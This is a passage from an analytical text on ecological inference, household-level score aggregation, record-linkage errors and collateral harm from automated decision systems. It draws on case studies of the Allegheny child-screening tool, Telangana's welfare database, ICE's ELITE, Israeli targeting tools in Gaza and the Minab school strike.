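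The bounds do not depend on this assumption. *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* takes a middle course by letting a group's rate change linearly with the group's share of the area's population, then calculating a range instead of a single estimate. The range may be too wide to decide a case, but it shows how much a precise estimate depends on assumptions.

### When individual data miss the cause

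Robinson's result led many researchers to prefer individual data whenever they could get them. This preference can produce the opposite mistake, the *atomistic* or *individualistic fallacy*, in which an analyst infers the causes of a group pattern from individual data alone.

Some causes exist only at group level. Loney and Nagelkerke (2014), in *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables*, point out that a person's risk of catching a sexually transmitted infection depends on how common it is in the population as well as on the person's own behaviour. A study of individuals in one town could not detect this effect, because everyone in it would face the same prevalence. The researchers might then attribute all differences in risk to behaviour and miss why the whole town had a high rate.

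In Robinson's data, about 4% of Black people were illiterate across New England, the Middle Atlantic, the East North Central and the Pacific regions, compared with about 19% across the other five regions, which included the whole South. A national correlation between individuals' race and illiteracy hides this difference. Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009), in *Revisiting Robinson*, reanalysed the 1930 census with a *multilevel model*, which estimates the effects of personal and state characteristics together. They found that the racial and immigrant make-up of the states did not explain the large differences in illiteracy between them. State laws segregating education were strongly associated with illiteracy, especially among Black people. Someone who saw only the individual correlation could easily have mistaken a result of school policy for a characteristic of Black people.

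Group data can sometimes provide better evidence than individual data, even about a cause that acts on individuals. Cyclists who choose to wear helmets may also ride more carefully, so comparing them with other cyclists could exaggerate the benefit of helmets. A law requiring helmets increases their use for a reason unrelated to each rider's caution. Loney and Nagelkerke describe Australian research in which helmet use rose sharply after such a law, but head injuries among cyclists followed much the same downward trend as those among pedestrians. This suggests that other road safety measures explained the decline. However, the law also discouraged cycling, especially among children, which weakens the comparison.

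An individual model that includes data about a person's home neighbourhood may be using the wrong area, because people also work, study and spend time elsewhere. Which places affect them, and for how long, may be unknown. The geographer Mei-Po Kwan called this the *uncertain geographic context problem* in 2012. Suppose someone spends 16 hours a day at home, where the pollution level is 10 units, and 8 hours at a workplace where it is 40. Their average exposure is 20, twice what their address would suggest. Redrawing the border around the home would not correct the error, because the missing exposure happens at work.

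### Area data in a person's record

Many systems attach area figures to people. A *deprivation index*, for example, ranks small areas using measures such as income, employment and health, and a model can use a person's postcode to look up the index for their area. This is reasonable if the model uses the index to describe the person's surroundings, which may affect them whatever their own income. The ecological fallacy arises when a system instead treats the index as a measurement of the person's own poverty. *Geography, inequities, and the social determinants of health in transplantation* observes that medical researchers often cite this fallacy as a limitation even in multilevel studies, which are designed to avoid it.

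Applying a neighbourhood model to individuals gives each resident the area's average. If 10% of residents are poor, everyone gets a score of 10%, which is 90 points too low for every poor resident and 10 points too high for everyone else. These errors cancel out across the area, so checking only the average would miss them. Using a school average in a student's risk score has the same effect.

An error in the area figure does not cancel out when scores are averaged. If the data are old and the true poverty rate has risen from 10% to 15%, the scores are on average 5 points too low. Independent errors in 100 separate measurements would mostly offset one another, but averaging 100 copies of one outdated figure leaves its error unchanged. Because everyone in the area has the same score, a threshold flags either all of them or none, so the system is in effect selecting places even though its outputs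 name people.

North Carolina's voter file shows how poorly an address can predict a person's ethnicity. The state has 266,577 registered Hispanic voters, but no precinct is more than 27% Hispanic. A system that predicted ethnicity from precinct alone, and labelled people Hispanic when the probability exceeded 50%, would miss all of them and still be about 95% accurate overall.

Adding surnames helps. *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG), a method that US regulators have used to look for racial disparities in lending, starts with the racial make-up of people with a given surname and adjusts it for the make-up of the person's area. With two groups, A and B, the calculation is

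odds of A = (odds of A given the surname) × (odds of A in the area) / (odds of A overall).

Suppose half the people with a certain surname belong to group A and half to group B, and A makes up 20% of the whole population. Someone with this surname has a 97% probability of belonging to A in an area where 90% of people do, and a 17% probability in an area where 5% do. Everyone with the surname in the second area gets the same 17%, including those who belong to A.

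The method assumes that, within each group, surname and place of residence are unrelated. Even when this is true, a 50% threshold misclassifies the members of A who have that surname and live mostly among members of B. These people may differ from the rest of A in income or in how lenders treat them, so the errors can also distort estimates of the gap between the groups.

Replacing the area average with an estimate for each group in each area would reduce the problem if the estimates were accurate. Kuriwaki and McCartan cite a 2015 test by de Benedictis-Kessner, who used voter files from five states to check estimates of Democratic registration by race within precincts. King's method and a later, related method were off by about 15 percentage points on average, and Goodman's regression by more than 68. A system that applied even the better estimates to individual voters would give everyone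 of the same race in a precinct the same error.

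## When one score covers a whole household

While an area model gives every resident the same average, a household system usually combines each person's score or record into one result for the whole household. The rule for combining them affects how often the system wrongly flags a household.

### Rules for combining scores

Under the *any-member rule*, a system flags a household if at least one member's score exceeds the threshold. The *maximum rule* gives the household its highest member score, so it flags the same households at the same threshold. The *mean rule* gives the household the average of its members' scores.

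Suppose a classifier wrongly flags each person who lacks a trait with probability f. A household of n people, none of whom has the trait, avoids a flag only if the classifier clears all of them. If its errors are independent, the probability of that is (1 − f)^n. The chance that the any-member rule wrongly flags the household is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If f is 1%, this gives a false flag chance of about 2% for a household of two, 3.9% for four and 5.9% for six. A family of six is almost three times as likely as a couple to get a false flag, even though the classifier is equally accurate for each person.

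The rule also makes the system less likely to miss a household with true cases. If the classifier catches 90% of people with the trait, a household with two of them has at most a 1% chance of going unflagged.

If the example town's 100 people with the trait all live in different households, the any-member rule flags about 90 of those households and 95 of the other 2,400. Its precision is 49%, almost the same as the classifier's for people. But the 185 flagged households contain about 650 people without the trait, whereas the classifier wrongly flagged 99. If the 100 people with the trait instead fill 25 households, the rule flags all 25 along with 98 others, and precision falls to 20%.

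An agency can offset the extra false flags by raising the threshold. To wrongly flag only 1% of four-person households, it would have to cut the false-flag rate per person to about 0.25%, and it would then miss more true cases. A single threshold would still wrongly flag large families more often than small ones.

Under the mean rule, random errors in different directions partly cancel out, but other members' lower scores can hide one person's high score. Suppose that scores follow bell curves of equal width for people with and without the trait, and that the original threshold catches 90% of people with the trait and wrongly flags 1% of those without it. To compare the rules fairly, the agency adjusts the household threshold so that each rule wrongly flags 1% of four-person households without a true case. The maximum rule then catches 79% of households in which exactly one person has the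 trait, while the mean rule catches 30%. If all four people have it, both rules catch nearly every household. Averaging therefore works best for traits that members share, and the maximum works better when one person's situation matters on its own.

### When errors run in families

People who live together often share an address, a surname and relatives with official records, so a system's errors about them are seldom independent. If the system always makes the same error about every member, the household's false-flag rate is f whatever its size, or 1% in the example. If it never wrongly flags more than one member of a household, the rate is n × f, or 4% for four people. The 3.9% from the formula is therefore close to the worst case.

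In an intermediate case, suppose a faulty shared record causes the system to wrongly flag all four members of 0.5% of households, and separate errors raise each person's total risk of a false flag to 1%. The system would then wrongly flag at least one person in about 2.5% of households.

Correlated errors therefore reduce the number of wrongly flagged households, but they also make agreement between household members weaker evidence. A reviewer who sees two flagged siblings may take each flag as support for the other, even when both flags came from the same entry in a parent's file.

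### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a household maximum in child protection since August 2016. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps staff decide which reports of suspected neglect to investigate. It does not affect decisions on reports of abuse, because state law requires the county to investigate them all. A call screener takes the details, runs the tool and makes a recommendation to a supervisor.

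For each child, the model estimates the probability that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. It draws on child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, mental health and birth records, including those of parents and other people named in the report. The tool converts each probability to a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5% of the children's records in the developers' test data, so a 20 means the estimate was in the top 5%.

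The Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores all children in the household and any others the screener adds to the case, whether or not the caller described them as victims. The screener sees only the highest score. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) gives an example in which two children score 12 and 16 and the screener sees 16. Adding a child can therefore raise the score the screener sees but cannot lower it.

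The first version of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool predicted both removal and the chance of another report. It took the higher of the two scores for each child, and then the highest score among the children. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that the developers dropped the prediction of another report because repeated calls could come from a custody dispute, for example, and because a model that predicted calls tended to over-represent Black children.

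The second version, introduced in late 2018, added a *high-risk protocol* that applied if any child scored 18 or more and any child was 16 or younger. One child could be enough to make the household high-risk, though as written, two different children could also meet the conditions. The screener saw a "high-risk" label with no number, and the county investigated unless a supervisor overrode the decision and documented the reason. A low-risk protocol, which recommended no investigation, initially required every child in the household to score below 11 and be at least 12 years old. At first, 24% of reports fell under the high-risk protocol and 4% under the low-risk one.

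Scores of 18 to 20 cover only 15% of children's records by design, so the household rule explains much of the difference between 15% and 24%. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) gives an average of 2.27 children per report. If siblings' scores were independent, about 31% of reports of that size would include a child with a score of at least 18. If siblings always had the same score, 15% would. The actual share, 24%, is between these figures, as expected if siblings' scores are correlated. The comparison is rough because the protocol also has an age condition and the average comes from a longer period.

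Correlation between siblings also led the developers to overstate the first version's accuracy. They had measured it by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance. The original figure was 77–78%, but some children in the test data had siblings in the training data, so the model was partly tested on families it had been trained on. Allegheny County later gave a figure of 70%. For the second version, the developers kept all the children in a report together, in either the training data or the test data, and obtained an AUC of 76%.

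### An audit of the scoring rule

*The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit of the tool by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), illustrates the household rule with three invented siblings, aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18. The caller is worried about the five-year-old. That child's own score is 5, but under the county's rule a screener would see the whole family as high-risk.

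The county gave the auditors the weights of the model in use in July 2021 and records of reports made from 2010 to 2014, which were similar to the data used for the second version. The auditors calculated what screeners would have seen under several rules. With separate scores for each child, Black and non-Black families would have received most scores at similar rates, except for scores of 1 and 20. With one score per household, scores rose for everyone, but more for Black households. Under the high-risk protocol, 33% of Black households and 20% of non-Black households would have received the "high-risk" label.

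Black households had higher average scores than non-Black households with the same number of children. Family size alone therefore does not explain the difference, even though the maximum tends to rise with each additional child. The gap was wider among larger groups. In reports with five or more individual records, the tool would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of non-Black households.

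Some of the model's inputs also combine information about several people. One records whether anyone in the household has ever been in the county jail, which was true of 65% of Black households and 40% of others. The more people a report covers, the more likely one of them has such a history, which can raise a child's score. When the auditors retrained the model without these "ever-in" inputs, the AUC barely changed, from 0.739 to 0.737. The racial gap in the larger reports narrowed only from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points, so most of the gap had other causes.

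HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023) lists race among the model's inputs, but Allegheny County states that the tool does not use race, as do Rittenhouse and colleagues. The disparities arise from other records that are more common for some racial groups than for others. The definition of a household's race also matters. The auditors followed the county's practice and counted a household as Black if the data listed at least one person in the report as Black, which is another any-member rule.

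The developers had generally measured accuracy child by child, although screeners received one result per household. The auditors measured the tool's performance using six combinations of scores and outcomes, some for children and some for households. The tool often performed best under the developers' method. When the auditors measured by household, it sometimes had a lower AUC, more false positives and larger racial gaps. They also noted that courts ordered removal for fewer than half the children with the top score of 20.

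The audit has two main limits. The auditors calculated labels from past data, so they could not show what screeners did after seeing them. Some of their assumptions about the tool also remained unconfirmed because the county did not reply to their two requests for comment before publication.

### What happened to decisions

Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions on reports about Black and White children before and after the tool's introduction in August 2016, using 79,725 reports of the kind that screeners can dismiss. Before the tool, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a White child. The gap then shrank by 3.3 points. For reports with the highest risk scores, it shrank by 6 points, or 65%. An earlier draft, cited in a 2024 research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, had put the reduction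 for that group at 83%.

This method assumes that the gap would otherwise have stayed the same, but another policy introduced at about the same time could have narrowed it. To address this when studying removals, the researchers used abuse reports, which the county had to investigate with or without the tool, as a comparison group. Relative to that group, the racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or about half. This estimate is uncertain and statistically significant only at the 10% level. The simpler before-and-after comparison gave a similar fall of 1.9 points, with less statistical uncertainty.

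The overall gap in investigations partly widened again in later years, but the narrowing lasted among the highest-risk reports. The researchers attribute much of the effect to the high-risk protocol, which set the same default for Black and White families. They warn that a tool without such a default might have different results.

They also measured errors, counting a false negative when the county dismissed a report and a child from it entered foster care within six months. As a share of all reports, false negatives fell by 22% for White children and 11% for Black children. The result for false positives depends on the definition. If a false positive is an investigation with no foster care placement in the next six months, the rate fell overall but rose in the highest-risk group. If it is an investigation that confirmed no allegation, the rate fell in every risk group.

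Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that the benefits probably outweigh the extra investigations, because a dismissed report can leave a child in danger and an investigation can lead to help at home. The auditors give more weight to the harm investigations can do. They write in *The Allegheny Family Screening Tool’s Overestimation of Utility and Risk*, published in Logic(s), that families describe investigations as frightening, invasive and stigmatising, and that most US investigations end without a finding of maltreatment. Neither side measured how much an unnecessary investigation harms a family, so weighing the benefits against the harm remains a matter of judgement.

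Two of the study's three authors, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, built the tool under contract to the county, still work with the county on other projects and have interests in a data consultancy. They disclose these ties, and other researchers can request the data, but independent replication would still be valuable. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services also cites an evaluation that the county commissioned from Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, who did not build the tool. It found that the racial gap in investigations fell by 32%. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that the tool did not increase the overall rate of investigation but appeared to change which children the county investigated.

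The audit and the 2026 study can both be right because they make different comparisons. The audit compared scoring rules on the same past reports and found larger racial differences with a household label than with separate scores for children. The study compared decisions made with the tool to earlier decisions made without it. Before the tool, screeners were about 6 percentage points more likely to investigate Black families than White families with the same risk score and similar reports. A tool that labels more Black households high-risk can still reduce the racial gap in investigations if screeners' own judgement had produced a larger one.

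Human decisions also affect the outcomes, so the labels don't fully determine them. Supervisors overrode about a quarter of the early default investigations, and screeners partly discounted scores that a software fault had distorted.

Neither the audit nor the study isolates the effect of the household rule on decisions. The county could test this by showing some screeners only the household's highest score and others every child's score. The study would also miss one kind of error that the rule can cause, because it counted a removal if any child in the report entered foster care. If the tool flagged a household because of one sibling and a court removed another, the study would count this as a success, although the tool had identified the wrong child.

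### A car record in Telangana

A household rule can be as harmful when it relies on ordinary records as when it relies on predictions. In the Indian state of Telangana, a family qualifies for subsidised food if its income is below a limit, it has no four-wheeled vehicle, and no member has a regular job or owns a business such as a shop. One member's record can therefore disqualify the whole family. Since 2016 the state has checked these conditions with Samagra Vedika, a system that combines records from up to 30 government databases. Officials had to consult its result before deciding, and give reasons and evidence if they decided differently.

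Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation with Al Jazeera, describes the case of Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow who peels garlic for a living. The state cancelled her food card in 2016. In 2021, after a four-year wait, it rejected her application for renewal because the family supposedly had a car. The system had wrongly matched her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. The card would have let the couple buy up to 12 kilograms of rice at one rupee per kilogram, when the market price was about 40 rupees.

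With help from a local charity, Bee found the car's registration number and its real owner. Officials accepted that the system had made a mistake but then said her family's income was too high, which the investigation found was also untrue. In January 2024 she was still waiting for a card. Another woman, Maher Bee, lost her claim because of a car her family did not own. Polio had left her husband unable to drive. In November 2023 the state's High Court found her eligible for a card when the government next issued them.

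The state cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. Some of these decisions came before Samagra Vedika, and many may have been correct. In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to visit families to check the cards cancelled since 2016. By July, 491,899 families had applied for a check. The state had processed 205,734 applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5%.

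That percentage is not an error rate for all the cancellations. The families who applied may have had stronger cases than the rest, so the overall rate could be lower. Other families may have been eligible but never heard about the check or gave up, and most applications were still pending. The approvals amount to about 0.8% of all the cards covered by the court's order, or more than 15,000 households.

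Jayesh Ranjan, the official in charge of the state's information technology department, defended the system to the investigators, saying that in-person checks had been opaque and prone to corruption and that departments had found "very high levels of accuracy" in samples. The government also said the system attached a house or vehicle to the wrong person less than 5% of the time, and claimed to have corrected most of these errors. In The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024), Ranjan said that the system filtered out up to 95% of spurious applications, compared with 84% before, and that the investigation had highlighted a single wrongly excluded applicant.

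The 95% figure measures how many ineligible applications the system catches, not how many eligible families it rejects, so it is not an answer to the complaint. The claim about a single applicant conflicts with the state's own 15,471 approvals. SQ Masood, the activist who brought the Supreme Court case, replied that the system had wrongly excluded thousands of people.

### Matching records to people

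Bee's case was a *linkage error*, in which a system attaches a record to the wrong person or household. Telangana's databases do not share a reliable identifier, and the same name can appear with different spellings, initials or spacing. In its 2024 technical account of the system, Amnesty International calls the general method *entity resolution*. Based on the state's own presentations, the system appears to compare names, addresses, birth dates, phone numbers and fathers' names.

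Entity resolution has three stages. The first, *blocking*, groups records that look broadly alike so that the software compares records only within each block. Telangana needed this step because its more than 380 million records would make about 72 quadrillion possible pairs. However, the software may never compare two records of the same person if they fall into different blocks. In the second stage, it scores each remaining pair for similarity and treats the pair as a match if the score passes a threshold. In the third, it groups matching records into a single profile.

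A low threshold accepts more matches between different people, such as two men with similar names, while a high threshold misses more records that belong together. When the records concern assets or jobs that disqualify a family, a false match can deny food to an eligible family, and a missed match can let an ineligible one keep its card. Amnesty argues that governments have a financial reason to prefer a low threshold, because they justify such systems by the fraud the systems uncover. This incentive is plausible, but there is no public evidence of how Telangana set its threshold.

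False matches can accumulate even when each one is very unlikely. Suppose software compares the four members of a family with a million vehicle records, and each comparison has a one in 100 million chance of a false match. Over four million independent comparisons, the family's chance of at least one false match is 3.9%, the same as in the earlier example with a 1% error rate per person. Blocking reduces the number of comparisons, but the pairs it keeps are the most similar and so the easiest to confuse.

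Amnesty could not measure the real error rates. The state had refused journalists' requests for the source code because the supplier, Posidex Technologies, had rights over it. Amnesty spent a year planning to use invented records to test a general-purpose product from the same company, but the price was too high.

Linkage errors also affect the Allegheny tool. The county uses probabilistic matching to find duplicate identities but misses some, so a child's score can omit records held under a second identity. The maximum rule can hide this error if a sibling has a higher score. Tools that match people to addresses for immigration enforcement have the same problem.

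### Reasons to use a household unit

For some decisions, a household is still the right unit. People who live together often share money, so a personal income test could treat the non-earning partner of a well-paid worker as destitute. A family's car can be good evidence of its means, whichever member owns it. Telangana's family rule might have been reasonable in Bee's case if the car had belonged to her husband. But the rule makes accurate matching more important, because one wrong record affects everyone in the household.

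Children in the same home can also share a risk, such as a violent adult or unsafe housing. Allegheny required staff to assess every child in a report long before it had a screening tool, and in its documents it describes the choice of which child to label the alleged victim as "somewhat arbitrary". A teacher may report concern about a pupil without knowing that a baby at home is in greater danger. A tool that scored only the pupil would miss the baby. The mean rule might miss the baby too, especially if several older children had low scores.

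Visiting by household can save work and spare families repeated interviews, but the saving depends on how many flagged people live together. In the example town, the classifier flags 189 people. If everyone with the trait lives in a different household, the flagged people live at about 185 addresses, so visiting by household saves almost nothing. If people with the trait live together in groups of four, the flagged people live at about 123 addresses.

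An agency can act on a household without reducing its evidence to one number. Allegheny could show screeners every child's score, so they would know that the 18 in the ACLU's example belonged to the 15-year-old, not to the child the caller was worried about. This would take longer to read, and screeners might pay too little attention to siblings with low scores. In Telangana, Masood has asked the state to notify people when it rejects their applications. If the notice also gave the registration number of the supposed family car, an applicant could look up its owner.

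## Harm to people who were not the target

Deputies in Pasco County wrote citations to a mother because her son was on their list. The citations would have harmed her just as much if every name on the list had been correct. *Collateral harm* is harm to people who were not the intended subject of an output, whether or not the output was correct. It differs from a false positive, which is a mistake about the flagged unit, and a system's error rate does not include it. Collateral harm usually arises because the action unit is larger than the output unit.

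### Persons, households and blocks

The example town's classifier flags 189 people, of whom 90 have the trait and 99 do not. If officers could act on each person without affecting anyone else, they would wrongly affect those 99. Suppose they search homes instead. For simplicity, assume that each flagged person lives in a different household of four, and that none of the ten people the classifier missed lives in those households. The searches then affect 756 people, 666 of whom do not have the trait.

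| | Flagged person | Others in the household |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flag | 90 | 270 |
| False positive | 99 | 297 |

Apart from the 90 people with the trait, the searches affect 666 people. An audit of the classifier would count only 99 of them as false positives. The other 567 were never flagged, and 270 of those live with someone whom the classifier flagged correctly. Even if the town eliminated every false positive, officers would still search the homes of those 270 people.

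The town could also act on whole blocks. Suppose it chooses ten blocks of 100 people each that together contain 40 of the true cases. Their rate of 4% is four times the town's average, so they may be a good choice, but the action affects 960 people without the trait.

| Action unit | People with the trait reached | Others affected | Others per person reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 189 persons | 90 | 99 | 1.1 |
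| 189 households | 90 | 666 | 7.4 |
| 10 blocks | 40 | 960 | 24 |

These figures count the people affected but don't measure how much each person is harmed. An extra patrol on a block harms each resident much less than a search of their home would. If a search did each bystander ten times as much harm as a patrol, searching the households would do about seven times as much total harm as patrolling the blocks, even though the patrols affect more people.

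### When several things have to be right

Officers looking for a particular person at home need more than a correct flag. They also need the person's current address, and the person has to be there when they arrive. The probability that all three conditions hold is

P(person) × P(address | person) × P(present | person and address),

where the vertical bar means "given that".

In the example town, the classifier's precision is about 48%. Suppose that 80% of the addresses are current and that 70% of people are at home when officers visit their current address, whether or not the flag was correct. The product of these three rates is about 27%, so officers find someone with the trait in about 50 of the 189 searches. The other 139 searches fail, 99 because the person flagged doesn't have the trait, 18 because the address is out of date and 22 because the person is out.

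The address errors also change who the searches harm. About 38 searches go to homes where no flagged person lives. If nobody in those homes has the trait, the number of people without it whose homes officers search rises only from 666 to 684. But about 150 of those 684 people have no connection to anyone the classifier flagged, so nothing in their family's records explains the search.

Using the overall figures of 80% and 70% assumes that the conditions are independent. Without that assumption, the success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 48%. Addresses for people with the trait will be less reliable than average if they move often to avoid the authorities, but may be more reliable if the authorities already watch them closely. An agency that tested its addresses on a general sample of residents would not know which was true.

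Better information helps only with the condition it concerns. Perfectly accurate address data would raise the number of successful searches from 50 to 63, but officers would still search the homes of all 99 people the classifier wrongly flagged.

### ELITE and the choice of neighbourhoods

The address confidence score in ICE's ELITE tool covers only one part of this chain. It does not measure whether ICE has grounds to detain the person or whether they will be at home.

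404 Media reports, based partly on sworn testimony from an ICE official, that ELITE takes addresses from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and other sources, and that ICE uses the tool to find places where many people it might detain could be living. 404 Media later published a version of the tool's user guide in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. In the tool's defence, DHS cites validation by officers. This could prevent visits to the wrong home, but it does not address concerns about operations that cover a whole neighbourhood.

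Suppose the map shows 40 people in one neighbourhood, each with a 50% chance of living at the listed address, and 25 in another, each with a 90% chance. On average, 20 of the listed people live in the first neighbourhood and 22.5 in the second, but an officer who counts the people on the map would choose the first. If the neighbourhoods have 2,000 and 1,000 residents, the first has 99 other residents for every listed person who lives there, compared with about 43 in the second.

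Out-of-date addresses may also cluster. A building with high tenant turnover can accumulate records of people who left years ago. Choosing the places with the most listed people may therefore favour places where the data are least accurate.

ELITE could still reduce harm to bystanders if ICE would otherwise patrol a whole city, because concentrating on places with many reliable addresses might affect fewer uninvolved people per arrest. But using ELITE to choose neighbourhoods could affect many more if ICE would otherwise visit one home at a time.

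404 Media published its report during a large ICE operation in Minneapolis, in which agents surrounded rideshare drivers and pepper-sprayed high school students. An ICE officer had also shot and killed a US citizen, Renee Nicole Good. These events show how operations in public places can harm people who are not on any list, whether or not ELITE influenced where agents went.

### Buildings, people and homes in Gaza

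The Israeli military has used several targeting and planning tools in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. The tools differ in their unit of output, but they can affect the same homes. Much of the public evidence comes from anonymous Israeli intelligence sources who spoke to the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Human Rights Watch, which had no access to the tools, analysed this reporting alongside Israeli officers' publications and data that the military had apparently put online by mistake.

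| Tool | What one output refers to | Reported use | Public confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Gospel (Habsora) | A structure | Listing buildings and tunnels to attack | The military's website described a closely similar tool in 2020 and 2023 |
| Lavender | A person | Marking suspected militants as targets | The military acknowledges a "database" |
| Where's Daddy? | A marked person at a location | Alerting operators when the person arrives, often at a family home | Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function |
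| Evacuation monitor | One of 620 areas on a map | Estimating how many civilians remain | Officers showed it to journalists |

The Gospel outputs structures, including, according to media reports, the family homes of suspected militants. Its classification of such a home depends on a judgement about one resident. Even if the building is correctly identified as that person's home, it can contain people who have nothing to do with any armed group.

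Intelligence analysts also told reporters that the lists included "power targets", civilian structures attacked to shock the population into pressuring Hamas. If this is accurate, harm to civilians was part of the purpose of those attacks.

Accounts differ on how much the Gospel does by itself. The Conversation cites +972's description of a system that generates targets "almost automatically". RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, says the military is unlikely to have AI as sophisticated and autonomous as reported. If RUSI is right, analysts do more of the selection than the reporting suggests, but the people inside a family home face the same danger either way.

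Lavender scores people on their estimated likelihood of belonging to an armed group, and officers set the threshold for marking someone as a target. Yuval Abraham's 2024 investigation for +972 and Local Call, *‘Lavender’*, reports that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, along with their homes, for possible air strikes. Abraham's sources said that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war.

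Neither the true precision nor the number of people in those homes is public, so these figures are hypothetical. If 90% of the 37,000 marked people were militants, 3,700 would be false positives. If each marked person lived in a separate home with four relatives, 148,000 relatives would be at risk. That total counts people exposed to possible strikes, not deaths, and it would be lower if some relatives were themselves marked. Raising the precision to 100% would not reduce the risk to relatives of correctly identified militants.

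The military itself may find the precision hard to measure. In 2023 the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool that Human Rights Watch believes is Lavender or is based on the same technology. It uses *positive-unlabelled learning*, in which developers start with people they already suspect of being militants and look for others with similar characteristics among people whose status is unknown. Without a confirmed group of civilians, they cannot directly count how often the model flags one. To work out the precision, they would need a reliable estimate of the base rate of militants or independent checks on a sample of flagged people.

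A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then the head of Unit 8200, suggests some characteristics such a tool might use, including being in a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Many civilians have to change both during a war, so a pattern that identified militants before October 2023 could wrongly flag more people afterwards.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. It called the system a "database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, in which the officer described using machine learning "for finding new terrorists", though the presentation does not show how officers used the scores during the war. Abraham's sources contradict the military's claim about independent examination.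 According to Longreads' (2024) summary of their account, officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and typically spent about 20 seconds on each target. Human Rights Watch could not establish how far the military combined the tools with other intelligence.

Where's Daddy? addresses the last condition in the chain, whether the target is present. It reportedly tracks people's phones and alerts operators when a tracked person enters a particular location. Making it more likely that the target is there can also put more bystanders at risk, because people tend to go home when their families are there too.

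Suppose officers in the example town move their searches from midday to the evening. The share of people at home at their current address rises from 70% to 90%, and the average number of other residents present rises from 1.5 to 3 per search. Officers now find someone with the trait in 65 searches instead of 50, but they encounter 567 other people instead of about 284. The number of bystanders per success rises from 5.6 to almost 9. A military could instead reduce civilian deaths by using the same location data to wait until a target was alone, so the effect depends on when and where it chooses to strike.

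The tracking may also be wrong. Human Rights Watch argues that phone location data are not accurate enough to establish that a specific person is in a specific place, and that people in conflict zones often change phones or numbers. If a relative is carrying the target's phone, the operator could be wrong about where the target is even when the tool locates the phone correctly.

The evacuation monitor concerns the people around a target. According to Human Rights Watch's summary of press reports, it used cell towers and other surveillance data to track more than a million phones, and coloured each of the 620 areas by how much of its population had left. Officers told journalists that this information influenced what the military could do in an area and which weapons it would use.

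An accurate figure for an area can be wrong for a single building in it, which is another example of the ecological inference problem. Suppose an area has 1,000 residents and 100 buildings, and 90% of the residents leave. An average of one person per building remains, but all 100 people might be sheltering in the same building. A planner who applied the average to that building would expect one civilian where there were 100.

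The estimate for the area may also be too low. A person whose phone has no power may seem to have left, and Israel had cut Gaza's electricity supply. If 200 of the 1,000 residents remained and half of their phones were dead, the monitor could show 90% evacuation when the true figure was 80%. Human Rights Watch also found population figures for each area in the source code of the military's evacuation website. The figures matched census data about ten years old, but Human Rights Watch could not confirm that the military used them to plan attacks.

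### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission also put the death toll at 157, including 123 children, and attributed the deaths to a US strike with two cruise missiles. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

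The school was on or beside a site that US records listed as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's military. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that public information showed a school there and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. A reviewer who had an outdated file and did not compare new images with old ones would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

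According to the reported findings, the site planners chose was no longer military, so the output was a false positive. This failure differs from a strike that hits the correct military target and kills people nearby. The UN mission found reasonable grounds for calling the strike a war crime, namely an attack directed at a civilian object. The children were not the intended subject of any output, because the record described a site and not the people in it.

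The unit also affects how serious the error looks in an audit. The Decoder refers to earlier reports that Maven Smart System, a US military targeting platform made by Palantir, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. If the school had been the only mistake among them, the error rate per target would have been 0.1%, even though that mistake killed at least 157 people.

Several chances to correct the record had already passed. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but that others missed the analyst's note and the military's systems did not exchange information. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN, July) that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that information about potential targets was badly out of date.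 Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) notes that these warnings appeared in the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

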